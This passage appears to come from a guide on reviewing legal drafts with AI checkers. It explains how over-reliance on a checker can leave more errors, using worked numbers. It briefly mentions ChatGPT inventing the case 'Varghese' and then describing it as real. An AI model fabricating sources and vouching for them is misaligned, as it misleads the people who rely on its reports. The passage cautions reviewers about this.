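Combining aids would cover some of these gaps, but they could all still miss the absence of the engineering study unless a checker works from a list of legal requirements, as the Default Assistant does.

A checker can also make the final document worse if the reviewer relies on it too much. Suppose a draft has 10 errors. The reviewer alone would find 5 of them, and a checker finds 7. If they tend to miss different errors and the reviewer still reads the whole draft with the same care, only 1 or 2 will remain. If the reviewer looks only at what the checker flagged, 3 will remain. With a weaker checker that finds 4, a reviewer who looks only at what it flagged will leave 6 errors, one more than without a checker.

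People are probably least careful with a checker that is usually right, as with drafts that are usually right. Relying on a checker is also riskier when the same model wrote the draft, as when ChatGPT invented *Varghese* and then described it as real. A reviewer can reduce both risks by using a different company's model and by reading the draft before the checker's report. Reading the draft first takes longer, so someone who uses a checker to save time may not do it.
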